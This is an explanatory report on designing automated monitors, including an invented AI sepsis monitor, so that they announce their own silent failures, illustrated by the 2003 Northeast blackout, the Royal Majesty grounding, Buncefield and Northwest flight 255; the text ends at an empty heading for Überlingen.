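# How automated monitors should announce their own silent failure to human operators

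## What it means for a monitor to fail silently

An automated monitor is a system that watches a process and alerts people when something is wrong. Grid companies use monitors to watch power lines, ships' crews to watch position and engines, hospitals to watch patients, and software firms to watch other software. The operator is the person who relies on the monitor and must act on what it reports. Most of the time a monitor has nothing to report, and the operator takes its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

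A working monitor is silent when the process is healthy, and a broken monitor is usually silent too. An absence of alarms can therefore mean either that the process is healthy or that the monitor has failed and nobody knows how the process is doing. A *silent failure* is a failure of the monitor that produces no signal the operator would notice. It produces *false calm*, a normal-looking display or an absence of alarms caused by the failed monitor. Operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy worked in false calm on the afternoon of the August 2003 blackout, after their alarm software had stopped. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, divides failures into signaled and unsignaled ones, according to whether the system warns its user.

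### The smoke alarm and its chirp

A household smoke alarm with a dead battery looks like a working one, and both are silent when there is no smoke. Manufacturers therefore make alarms chirp, with a short beep at intervals. *Smoke Alarms*, the City of Sacramento's advice page for residents, explains that the chirp means the battery is low and should be replaced right away.

A smoke alarm's low-battery chirp needs careful timing because it draws on the battery that is running out. The US National Fire Protection Association's alarm code (NFPA, 2019) sets that timing for smoke alarms with a non-replaceable battery. The chirp must begin while the battery can still power four minutes of full fire alarm followed by seven days of chirping. It must sound at least once a minute for seven days, and a resident may silence it for up to 12 hours. The alarm must also have a visible power-on light.

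This scheme misses some failures. The alarm may finish chirping while a family is away for two weeks, and it never chirps if someone has removed its only battery. Battery voltage also doesn't indicate whether the smoke sensor works, so a low-battery trigger cannot reveal a clogged sensor.

Some households wrongly believe that all their smoke and carbon monoxide alarms work. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) reports tests of 1,314 alarms in 985 homes. Among households that believed all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one that failed its first test. Households' doubts were often wrong too, since 40% of those that did not think all their alarms worked turned out to have no problem. Of the alarms tested, 13% worked only after attention to the battery, and another 9% still failed after the interviewer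 tried to fix them. A third of households with smoke alarms never test them. These percentages are rough because the response rate was only 6.9%, and people who let a stranger in to test their alarms may differ from those who do not.

### Stopped, stale or less competent

An AI monitor can break in more ways than a simple device like a smoke alarm. Its failures fall into three groups that call for different announcements. In an invented example, an AI system on a hospital ward reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results every five minutes and estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the risk is high, it alerts a nurse.

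Suppose the program crashes at two in the morning. The alert panel at the nurses' station runs on a different computer and still shows an empty list, as it does on any quiet night. The monitor has *stopped*, and because a crashed program cannot report its own crash, something outside it must. Engineers commonly use a *heartbeat*, a regular signal whose absence indicates that the sender, or the path from it, has failed. A *watchdog* is a separate device or program that raises an alert when an expected heartbeat does not arrive.

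On another night the program keeps running, but the link to the bedside equipment breaks at ten past two and the database goes on supplying the last values it received. A patient's blood pressure falls, but every five minutes the program computes the same low risk from the old reading. This is *staleness*, the condition of data that a system presents as current after updates have stopped. A heartbeat signal from the program would not reveal the problem, because it would arrive on time all night. But since the monitor is still running, it can check the age of the data and report it. If the link has failed for only one bed, the report should tell the nurse which one.

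Now suppose that the program runs, the data are fresh, and the ward has begun to admit heart patients whose medication slows the pulse. The system learned to recognize sepsis from patients whose pulse raced, so it gives the new patients low scores, even those who are developing sepsis. This is *degraded competence*, in which a monitor still runs on fresh data but has become worse at its task. The monitor's heartbeat signals and timestamps look normal, so staff can detect the problem only by comparing its answers with the correct ones. They can wait for the eventual diagnoses or use a *known-answer test*, a planted case with a known correct result, to check whether the monitor still detects what it should.

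Degraded competence is the hardest of these conditions to pin down. Every monitor misses some events, so a single miss does not prove that its performance has declined. A change in the data does not prove it either, because some shifts harm a model's performance and others do not, as Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They built a detector meant to respond only to the harmful shifts and tested it on a large set of hospital records from internal medicine. On the invented ward, an influx of younger patients might change every average in the data but leave the system as good at finding sepsis as before.

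Stale data and degraded competence can also produce the same symptom. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of machine-learning monitoring methods, gives a retail example in which one alert has three possible explanations. A marketing campaign may have temporarily brought in older shoppers, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or somebody may have changed the data format without notice while some of the inputs went stale, in which case the data pipeline needs repair. An alert that said only that the inputs looked unusual would leave the operator to work out which of these had happened.

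Writers on AI reliability use "silent failure" for more than one of these conditions. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) reserves the term for monitoring that stops without notice and lists undetected drift, the slow decline of a model, as a separate problem. Its example is a building's heating and ventilation system whose monitoring logs stop after a software update. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to failures that cause no explicit software error, and describes how a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its performance gets worse. This report's definition covers both uses, because in each case the operator sees no sign of a problem.

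### Alarms about the process and announcements about the monitor

A smoke alarm beeps in a fire and chirps when its battery is low. The beep is an alarm about the process being monitored, while the chirp is a *fault announcement*, a signal to the operator that the monitor itself has a problem.

*Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the International Electrotechnical Commission's alarm standard, makes this distinction formally for hospital equipment. It separates physiological alarm conditions, which arise in the patient, from technical ones, which arise in the equipment. The Johner Institute's guide to the standard for manufacturers, *IEC 60601-1-8*, uses a heart-lung machine as an example. Low oxygen saturation in a patient would be a physiological alarm condition. A failure of the whole alarm system is a technical one, and so is a failure of the machine's air-bubble detector, because an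 undetected bubble can block a blood vessel.

The technical category, however, includes more than announcements of a monitor's own faults. The same guide also classes air in the machine's tubing as a technical alarm, although in that case the detector is working and has found a danger. An operator who hears only that a technical alarm is active can't yet tell whether the monitor has detected a problem or is itself faulty. The standard also defines an alarm condition as a state that exists when the alarm system "has determined" that there is a hazard. An alarm system that has crashed can't determine anything, so some part that survives the crash has to announce it.

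Nurses pause alarms for good reasons, and a monitor silenced this way has not failed. But the risk is similar to that of a silent failure if the person who switched off the alarm goes home and the next shift does not know. The standard provides for a reminder signal that periodically indicates the alarms are off.

Psychologists who study warnings use two terms for how operators respond to a monitor. *Compliance* is the tendency to act when the monitor raises an alert, and *reliance* is the tendency to take no action while it is silent. The distinction goes back to an experiment that Meyer reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and was developed into a framework in Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* explains Meyer's idea by associating reliance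 with the state in which a silent alarm signals that "all is well".

Silent failures do harm because operators rely on the monitor. An operator who trusts its silence walks fewer rounds and checks fewer readings, which is sensible while the monitor works and is much of the reason for having one. If the monitor fails silently, nothing prompts the operator to resume those checks, and the operator may be worse off than someone who never had a monitor. A fault announcement has to end this reliance, but it is itself an alert, so it depends on compliance: the operator must believe it and act on it. Frequent false fault announcements would weaken that compliance. IEC gives a large number of false alarms as the leading reason people disable alarm signals.

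### Four design questions

Anyone who designs a fault announcement has to decide what triggers it, who receives it, how soon it arrives, and what the operator should do next.

The trigger for an announcement depends on the kind of failure. A low battery shows up as falling voltage, a crash as a missing heartbeat, staleness as data older than some limit, and degraded competence as wrong answers on known cases. Each trigger needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold causes more false announcements. A monitor can also announce failure by stopping a signal that is normally on. A checklist that the testing company Intertek uses for the US smoke-alarm standard UL 217 accepts three forms of trouble signal: a sound, a separate amber or orange light, or the power-on light going out. Unlike a chirp, a light going out needs no power at the moment of failure, but somebody has to notice that it is dark.

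A smoke alarm's low-battery warning reaches whoever is within earshot, normally someone who can change the battery. Larger organizations divide the response among different people. On the invented ward, restarting the crashed program takes a technician and watching the patients takes a nurse. A message that reaches only the technician may get the system repaired but leave the patients unobserved for an hour.

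How soon a monitor should announce its failure depends on how quickly the process it watches can go wrong unobserved. An alarm's battery runs down gradually, so the warning chirp can come days before the alarm fails. A crash can be announced only afterwards, so the designer can only shorten the time operators spend believing the monitor still works. Establishing that a monitor has lost competence may take weeks if the proof depends on confirmed diagnoses.

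The right response differs just as much. If the program has stopped, the nurses should go back to checking every patient by hand. If one bed's data are stale, somebody should go to that bed. For the heart patients only, the nurses should keep complying with the system's alerts, which may still be worth acting on, but stop relying on its silence as a sign that those patients are well. They could not learn this from a general "system fault" light.

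### What each kind of evidence can show

Accident reports give the most detailed accounts of silent failures, including which part broke, what the screens showed, and what people believed and did. But investigators choose cases by the damage done, so if a monitor fails overnight and no harm follows, there is no report. Accident reports therefore cannot be used to estimate how common silent failures are or how often an announcement prevented harm.

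Theory establishes what a missing message can prove under stated assumptions, such as how late a message may be. Its conclusions apply to any equipment that meets those assumptions, but they do not cover whether a tired operator will notice the result.

Engineering standards record what committees of specialists agreed to require. They are evidence of considered practice, often shaped by past accidents, but they do not show that the requirements work. They also leave much open. The IEC alarm standard, for example, does not specify which devices must have an alarm system or which circumstances must set off an alarm.

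Service records supply the missing rates, which depend on how failures are counted. CPSC's interviewers found alarms that weren't working on an ordinary day. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* counts failures during fires large enough to set off an alarm. In those fires, hardwired alarms operated 94% of the time and battery-powered ones 81%. The most common factor in the failures was trouble with the power source, including missing, disconnected and dead batteries. Homes with hardwired alarms may differ from the others in age and upkeep, so the type of power supply may not account for the whole gap.

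Experiments on people can isolate causes because researchers can give one group a fault announcement, withhold it from another, and compare what the two groups do. But experiments lose some realism, since a volunteer in an hour-long session may meet more monitor failures than a control-room operator meets in years, and may be more alert to them as a result.

Researchers testing AI systems can deliberately damage a monitor or its data and check whether a detector notices, knowing the right answer in advance. Tests under real working conditions are rarer. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 sources that present a method or tool for monitoring machine-learning systems; 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled ones, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. A detector that catches a planted fault in stored hospital records shows that it can produce a signal. It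 takes a trial on a ward to show whether a nurse would receive that signal in time and know what to do about it.

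## The 2003 blackout, where the alarms stopped and nobody was told

On August 14, 2003, a power failure spread from northern Ohio across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. It began on the lines of FirstEnergy, whose alarm software had stopped almost two hours earlier. Investigators used recorded phone calls, computer records and staff interviews to reconstruct, almost minute by minute, what the alarm system did and what the operators believed. The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating rules, published a second account, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

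### How the alarms stopped

FirstEnergy's operators watched the grid through an energy management system, software that collects measurements from power plants and substations, displays them and raises alarms. Some alarms signal that a switch has opened or closed, and others that a voltage or power flow has crossed a limit. Nobody can watch every reading on a large grid, so operators depend on alarms to know where to look.

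The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled partway through processing an event, and new data piled up in its input buffers until they overflowed. From then on no alarm sounded, appeared on a screen or printed in the log. The rest of the system went on collecting valid measurements of FirstEnergy's lines and sending them to neighboring organizations' computers.

Between 14:20 and 14:25, some remote terminals in substations also stopped working, which FirstEnergy attributed to data queuing up and overloading them. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, because of the stalled program, the queue to the terminals, or both. A standby server took over automatically, but the alarm program was still stalled when it was transferred, and the standby failed at 14:54. The standby would have helped if the fault had been in the first server's hardware, but this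 fault was transferred with the software.

By 15:08 FirstEnergy's IT staff had restarted the primary server. The startup diagnostics showed the computer and all the expected processes running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They had done a "warm" restart, which affects one machine. Only a "cold" restart of the whole system early the next morning cleared the fault. The IT staff did not check with the control room that alarms were arriving again, and they first heard of an alarm problem at 15:42, when an operator told them.

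### Where the warnings went

The operators got no warning that the alarms had failed, but the company's IT staff received an automatic page when each remote terminal failed and when each of the two servers did. None of these pages went to the control room. They also reported only that a machine had stopped, while the operators needed to know that the alarms had stopped. According to NERC, nothing about the server failures would have directly alerted the support staff that the alarm program had locked up earlier and independently.

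The Task Force thought FirstEnergy's IT staff would have been aware that losing both servers meant losing alarm processing, but FirstEnergy maintained that they did not know of the loss until 15:42. The Task Force found no sign that they contacted the control room about it at 14:54, when they began work, or at 15:08, when they finished. FirstEnergy had no formal procedure that required them to do so.

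The failure was also visible on the control room's strip charts, where pens traced the system's total load and the flow on important power lines onto a moving roll of paper. When both servers were down, the pens kept drawing the last valid value. The resulting flat line looked like a steady grid, but the data was stale. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the failed charts, although its notes mention a recorded conversation at 15:01 in which somebody spoke of "flatlining".

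The operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the usual one to three. This probably happened from 14:54 to 15:08 and again from 15:46 to 15:59, while the servers were down. FirstEnergy discovered the slowdown by testing the system after the blackout, not from an operator's complaint.

The operators had other hints. At 14:19 a caller mentioned that three remote connections had failed, and at 14:32 scheduling staff remarked that the totals on their pages were not updating. The operators rarely passed such clues to one another. The voltage operator sat across the hall from the transmission operators, and they kept separate handwritten logs. One log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, but NERC concluded that the operator had probably written it afterwards, using the time of the last known alarm.

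The operators also knew that their alarms could fail. The alarm program had failed before, and one person with experience as an operator told investigators that such failures were not unusual. This knowledge did not help anyone recognize that the alarms had failed that afternoon.

### Three lines lost without an alarm

While the alarms were out, FirstEnergy lost three of the 345-kilovolt transmission lines that supplied the Cleveland area. Each line touched a tree that had grown too tall beneath it, and protective equipment disconnected, or "tripped", the line. Its power then shifted onto the remaining lines.

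| Line | Time lost | Load, as a share of emergency rating | State of the alarm system | When the control room knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% | Both servers down | No evidence that it knew before the blackout, though FirstEnergy dates the discovery to a call at 15:36 |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88% | Server restarted, alarms frozen | By 15:56, when FirstEnergy mentioned it to a caller |
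| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93% | Server restarted, alarms frozen | 15:45, from a neighboring company's call |

An early warning came at 14:27, when the Star–South Canton line tripped and reconnected itself. Five minutes later American Electric Power (AEP), which owned the other end, called FirstEnergy to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment at the site, and the FirstEnergy operator answered that without any trouble or alarms they saw no problem. Because FirstEnergy reported no alarms, AEP decided a minute later to treat its fault recorder's correct readings as a "fluke".

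More calls came after the second line went out. Operators at two power plants reported voltage spikes, and another FirstEnergy control center asked whether something had happened near Lake Erie. The operators taking the calls began to think something was wrong, but not on their own system. One suggested it was "somebody else's problem", adding, "I'm not showing anything." In Meyer's terms, they relied on the monitor's silence so strongly that they overrode warnings from people.

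The operators could not have believed every caller, because some of the outside reports were misleading. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a fault on a line but named the wrong one, and the operator could see that power was still flowing on the line they named. With a working alarm system, the operators could have sorted good reports from bad. Without one, they checked the reports against out-of-date information and discounted them.

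At 15:42 the operator on the western desk told IT that nothing seemed to be updating and that "we've got something seriously sick". There is no indication that he told the other operators at that moment. By then all three lines were out. Lower-voltage lines had begun to overload and fail, and at 16:05:57 the heavily loaded Sammis–Star line tripped. That set off a chain of automatic disconnections that was too fast for anyone to stop and was complete by 16:13.

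### The missing alarm and the software fault

The Task Force observed that an alarm system can be set up to raise an alarm when it fails, just as it does for a failed line, and that FirstEnergy's had no such function. NERC put this first in its list of causes. FirstEnergy also ran no periodic diagnostics on the alarm program, so even the support staff had no way of knowing about the problem for 40 minutes, from 14:14 until the backup server failed at 14:54. Better communication between IT and the control room could have shortened the time operators went uninformed after 14:54, but not the 40 minutes before. A later North American standard requires notification when alarm processing fails.

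It took about eight weeks to find the cause of the stall. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* describes how engineers at GE Energy, which made the software, worked through roughly a million lines of alarm-processing code and reproduced the crash in a Florida laboratory by inserting delays. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order or at the same moment. During a window of only milliseconds, two processes had gained permission to write to the same data structure at once. That corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

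Mike Unum of GE Energy told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours at GE's customers' sites without triggering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued that makers of critical systems ignore a large body of research on building robust software. GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities.

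Both positions are compatible with the case for a fault announcement, because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the bug. It only requires a check on whether alarms are still coming out. A program caught in an endless loop is still running, which is why the diagnostics at 15:08 found all the processes in order. A heartbeat that showed only that the process existed would also have passed. A known-answer test would probably have caught the fault, by feeding in a dummy event every few minutes and confirming that its alarm reached the operators' screens.

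A cruder check would have counted alarms. NERC noted that on a typical day operators would expect scores of routine alarms in the more than 90 minutes that passed before they suspected a problem. A watchdog that compared the count with the usual rate could have alerted them well before then.

### The regional coordinator's lapse

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was also supposed to be watching FirstEnergy's lines. It was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, responsible for overseeing the grids of several dozen companies. One of its main tools was a state estimator, software that computes the condition of the whole grid from a limited set of measurements. The estimator normally ran every five minutes, and its results were the starting point for contingency analysis, which calculates whether the grid could withstand losing another line or power plant.

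At about 12:15 the state estimator produced a result with an error outside the acceptable range, because its model still showed an Indiana line as working after it had gone out of service. The software flagged the problem, and an analyst switched off the automatic five-minute trigger to deal with it. By 13:07 he had good results from running both programs by hand, and then he went to lunch without switching the trigger back on. The tool stayed idle until about 14:40, when a colleague noticed. This second failure, which lasted longer than the one the software had flagged, resembles a hospital alarm that someone pauses for a good reason and forgets to turn back on.

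When MISO's staff turned the trigger back on, the estimator failed again, this time because the model did not include the loss of a line in southern Ohio at 14:02. An engineer identified that line as the likely cause, but the control room wrongly told him that it was in service. The staff confirmed that it was out only after a call to PJM, the neighboring coordinator, at about 15:30. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, the same minute the third FirstEnergy line went out of service, and fully automatic operation returned at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

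MISO also used a second tool, which tracked the loading on selected groups of lines. It took its information about lines out of service from a database that companies did not have to update in real time, so it still treated Harding–Chamberlin as available after that line had tripped. NERC calculated that, with current data, the tool would have shown by 15:10 that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line. Hanna–Juniper tripped 22 minutes later. MISO did receive signals that FirstEnergy's circuit breakers had opened, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals.

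These lapses were unrelated to the bug in FirstEnergy's alarm program, but they left the organization best placed to correct FirstEnergy's picture of the grid with a faulty picture of its own for most of the same afternoon.

### What an announcement at 14:15 could have changed

*Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003) reported that within three days of the blackout, FirstEnergy said it had missed the line failures because its alarm system was not working. That was true, but it leaves open how much would have gone differently if the operators had known. If a message had appeared in the control room at 14:15, with a sound, saying that alarm processing had stopped and that operators should check the lines by hand, it would have come 50 minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

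The operators still had most of what they needed to watch the grid. NERC judged that they would have been "only partially handicapped" without alarms if they had known the alarms had failed. They could have scanned the displays themselves, called staff to the substations and asked MISO and AEP to watch more closely, although no procedure required them to tell MISO. Scanning would have been slow because the data were spread over many screens and the room had no map board showing the whole network. The screens were also probably at their slowest when the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05. Even if the operators had known about the alarms, they might well have needed several minutes to find that loss, but they seem not to have found it at all before the blackout.

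Announcing the alarm failure would probably have made the most difference in how operators handled phone calls. An operator who knew the alarms were dead would have had no reason to answer AEP's report of a tripped line by saying there had been no alarms. The calls at 14:32 and 15:19 would have substituted for the missing monitor.

An early warning could also have led to a safer repair, but only if it had prompted an earlier support call with GE. At 15:42 the IT staff discussed a cold restart with the operators and decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information for an unknown time. The risk was smaller at 14:15, but the staff did not yet know that a cold restart was the remedy. They established that in a call with GE late that day.

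Announcing the alarm failure could not have prevented the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line, which hit a tree while loaded to only 44% of its rating and which nobody had reason to think was in danger. After that, the grid could no longer safely withstand the loss of certain other lines or plants. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this, but the Hanna–Juniper line failed after 26. To use that time, the operators would have had to run a contingency analysis, which FirstEnergy did not do routinely, and then act on the results. Shifting production between power plants would not have been enough, because FirstEnergy lacked the resources to relieve the lines that way in time. NERC suggested that the operators might have considered reconnecting Harding–Chamberlin in an emergency, but the Task Force thought it unlikely that a line already in contact with a tree would have stayed in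 service.

The remaining option was load shedding, which means cutting off customers on purpose. The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts in the Cleveland–Akron area before Sammis–Star tripped could have averted the blackout. NERC put the amount at 2,000 megawatts after the loss of Star–South Canton, or 2,500 after a substation failure at 15:59. Even 1,500 megawatts was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total demand that afternoon. The amount needed grew quickly as more lines failed, so if operators had known earlier, they would have needed to shed less.

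FirstEnergy probably could not have carried out the load shedding. It had no automatic load shedding and could disconnect few customers by remote control, so its plans relied on sending people out to operate switches. Its operators had never had simulator training for emergencies. After the blackout, NERC ordered the company to develop the ability to shed 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes.

FirstEnergy neither declared an emergency nor shed load in the 24 minutes between 15:42, when an operator reported the computer failure, and the loss of the Sammis–Star line. This is the closest thing to a test of whether announcing the failure at 14:15 would have helped, but it is not a fair one. By 15:42 the operators were trying to understand a failing grid and a failing computer system at the same time, whereas at 14:15 they would have had only the computer to deal with.

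NERC treated the missing alarm-failure detection, the uncut trees and the weak regional coordination as each necessary for the blackout, so removing any one could have prevented it. A more recent retrospective by the trade publication btw.media argues that seeing the line failures would not by itself have guaranteed an effective emergency response. The two views are close. An announcement in the control room at 14:15 would very probably have made operators aware that something was wrong before the second line failed. Whether it would have prevented the wider blackout depends on whether FirstEnergy's operators would have cut power to part of Cleveland, which they had neither the training nor the equipment to do quickly.

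## Accident investigations at sea, in the air and at a fuel depot

FirstEnergy's alarm system had no way to announce its own failure. The satellite navigation receiver on the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* had four ways to do so, but the crew still navigated by the failed receiver for about 33 hours before the ship ran aground. Official investigations of that grounding, three other accidents and a misleading weather display show how an announcement can go wrong even when a system is designed to make one.

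### *Royal Majesty*, 1995

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it struck Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its account in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

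About an hour after departure, the ship's GPS antenna cable separated at the connector. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Dead reckoning is reasonable for a few minutes, but it doesn't correct for wind and current, and a steady wind was pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The estimated position kept advancing along the planned route, so the display didn't look frozen, as it would have with stale data.

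The receiver signaled the change in four ways:

| Signal | Intended recipient | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in all | Anyone nearby | The receiver was in the chart room, behind a wall and about 15 feet from the navigation console |
| The marks "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite solution), shown continuously | Anyone reading the receiver's screen | The marks were very small, and every watch officer testified to not having seen them |
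| Status bits in the data stream, changed from "valid" to "invalid" | The autopilot | STN Atlas, its manufacturer, had not programmed it to read them |
| A switch that could turn on an external alarm | A siren or light chosen by the installer | The installer had not connected one |

The officers visited the receiver every hour to copy its coordinates onto a chart, so the marks were in front of them more than 30 times. They knew what the marks meant, but they had often seen them during brief GPS dropouts, which the crew called "chopping". Each dropout set off the chirps and the marks, and it usually ended within minutes. The NTSB suggested that the officers had perhaps learned to pay the marks little attention. The receiver announced a permanent loss the same way as a temporary one, and every earlier loss had been temporary.

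The autopilot could have relayed the warning to the officers' console. Raytheon, which made the receiver, and STN Atlas both used an industry-standard data format, but the format had no code for a receiver working by dead reckoning. Raytheon therefore kept the GPS label and flagged the data as invalid. STN Atlas assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields or an unchanging position, so it saw no need to check the flags. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the association responsible for the format, attributed the mismatch to different design philosophies. It still faulted STN Atlas, which had claimed compatibility with the format, for ignoring the flags.

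The autopilot also had a loud alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate by more than 200 meters. While the GPS was working, the two estimates were largely independent. After the cable failed, both came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed while the ship drifted away from both. The officers had come to depend on this alarm because chopping usually set it off. The NTSB called this dependence a "primary/backup inversion", a term from the aviation researchers Wiener and Curry for treating a backup warning as the main source of information.

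The ship convincingly appeared to be on course. A map on the radar display showed it on its planned track, and the hourly positions on the chart agreed because they came from the same receiver. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar at about the expected time and place, but it was probably a different buoy, some 15 miles from the right one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain, when asked, that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The second officer also took no action when lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water dead ahead.

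Two other instruments could have exposed the error. The depth alarm was still at its harbor setting of zero. If it had been set to the usual three meters, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The other instrument was an automatic logger at the back of the bridge, whose printouts nobody was reading. It was fed by the GPS and had been printing courses of 197° and 000° since the first afternoon, while the ship was steering about 336°.

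According to the NTSB, the officers "would have been alerted" soon after leaving Bermuda if the installer had connected an external alarm, or if the receiver had kept sounding until somebody silenced it. A continuous alarm would almost certainly have brought someone to the receiver, but that person might still have mistaken the problem for chopping, silenced the alarm and gone back to work, with only the small marks on the screen to show the fault. A reminder that repeated for as long as the receiver had no satellite signal would have addressed this.

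The ship's owner chose a different solution. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent to shipping organizations two months after the grounding, describes the replacement receiver, which has no dead-reckoning mode and blanks its position when it loses the satellite signal. The blank should set off the autopilot's alarm at once. The crew loses dead reckoning as a backup but can no longer mistake an estimated position for a satellite fix.

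Some mariners objected to this attention to equipment. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* argues that the overriding cause was neglect of basic navigation. The officers would have learned that something was wrong if they had used a longer radar range, watched the depth, or compared the GPS with Loran-C, an older land-based radio system that showed the ship's true position. The article also accuses NTSB of concentrating on automation to the virtual exclusion of basics. This is unfair, because the NTSB report says that good watchkeeping could have prevented the grounding. But blaming the officers doesn't explain why experienced people stopped making these checks. NTSB suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS had made the checks seem unnecessary. If so, only a noticeable fault announcement could have told the officers that the GPS was no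 longer reliable.

### Buncefield, 2005

A gauge at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, failed without giving a fault signal. On the night of December 10, 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol into the depot's Tank 912. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the control room's display kept showing the same plausible level while the tank filled. The main account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators responsible for major accident hazards in England and Wales.

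The gauge had three high-level alarms, but all used the stuck reading, so none could sound. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the vapor cloud and alerted the staff. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, and the cloud exploded almost immediately, probably ignited by a spark from the firewater pump. More than 40 people were injured, none fatally, and the fire burned for five days.

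A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow and sounded an alarm without using the gauge. Staff could run a known-answer test on it by moving a lever that simulated a full tank, but a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Testing the switch could then disable it, because the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position in which the switch did not work.

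The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, so the staff had ample warning that it was unreliable. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in the contractor. Because each repair seemed to work, nobody entered the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

A system can detect a stuck gauge by comparing its reading with another measurement. The level in a tank normally rises when fuel flows in, and later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. But a steady level does not always indicate a fault, because a tank could fill from the pipeline while road tankers drew fuel from it. The supervisors also could not directly read the flow in this pipeline, which people elsewhere controlled. Shortly before the explosion,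 the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour without their knowledge.

The operators were not well placed to spot the flat reading themselves. The gauging system had one screen, which could show only one tank in full at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others. The operators were also used to relying on alarms instead of watching levels.

Some supervisors had improvised a backup using a small alarm clock. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, they used a tank's spare capacity and filling rate to work out when it should be nearly full, and set the clock to ring then. This was a sound idea because the clock would still ring if the tank's gauge stuck. But they used it only for the one pipeline they controlled, and the petrol that overflowed came through another.

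### Northwest Airlines flight 255, 1987

On August 16, 1987, an MD-82 airliner crashed just after take-off from Detroit. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) N312RC, Sunday 16 August 1987* reports that 154 of the 155 people aboard and two others died. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The NTSB noted that neither pilot had recited the taxi checklist, and that the spoken take-off warning, which should have alerted them to the unextended flaps and slats, did not sound.

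The warning unit had lost its 28-volt electrical supply. The NTSB traced the interruption to a circuit breaker but could not determine how it had happened. The aircraft's stall warnings still sounded, so the failure was only partial, and a general test of whether the warning equipment was "on" would not have been enough to detect it.

The warning unit had a light that came on when its self-monitor found an internal failure and stayed on until somebody opened the unit and reset it (NTSB, 1988). Investigators recovered the unit almost undamaged, and the light had not been triggered. The fault was in the power supply, outside the circuits that the self-monitor checked, which is consistent with the light not coming on.

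The cockpit's overhead panel also had a fail light for the warning unit. The Detroit Free Press reported testimony that the simulators for this type of aircraft turned on the light when the take-off warning lost power, and that a witness could not explain why. A pilot trained in the simulator could reasonably have taken a dark light as proof that the warning had power, but in the real aircraft the light did not come on when power was lost. In *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988), the NTSB recommended rewiring the existing light so that a loss of power would turn it on.

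The crew could also have tested the warning. According to AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, Northwest required a test when a crew first took over an aircraft. This crew had taken over in Minneapolis and presumably tested the warning there, but was not required to test it again in Detroit. After the accident, the regulator required a test before every take-off. A known-answer test shows only that a monitor works at that moment, so a silent failure can last until the next test.

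### Überlingen, 2002

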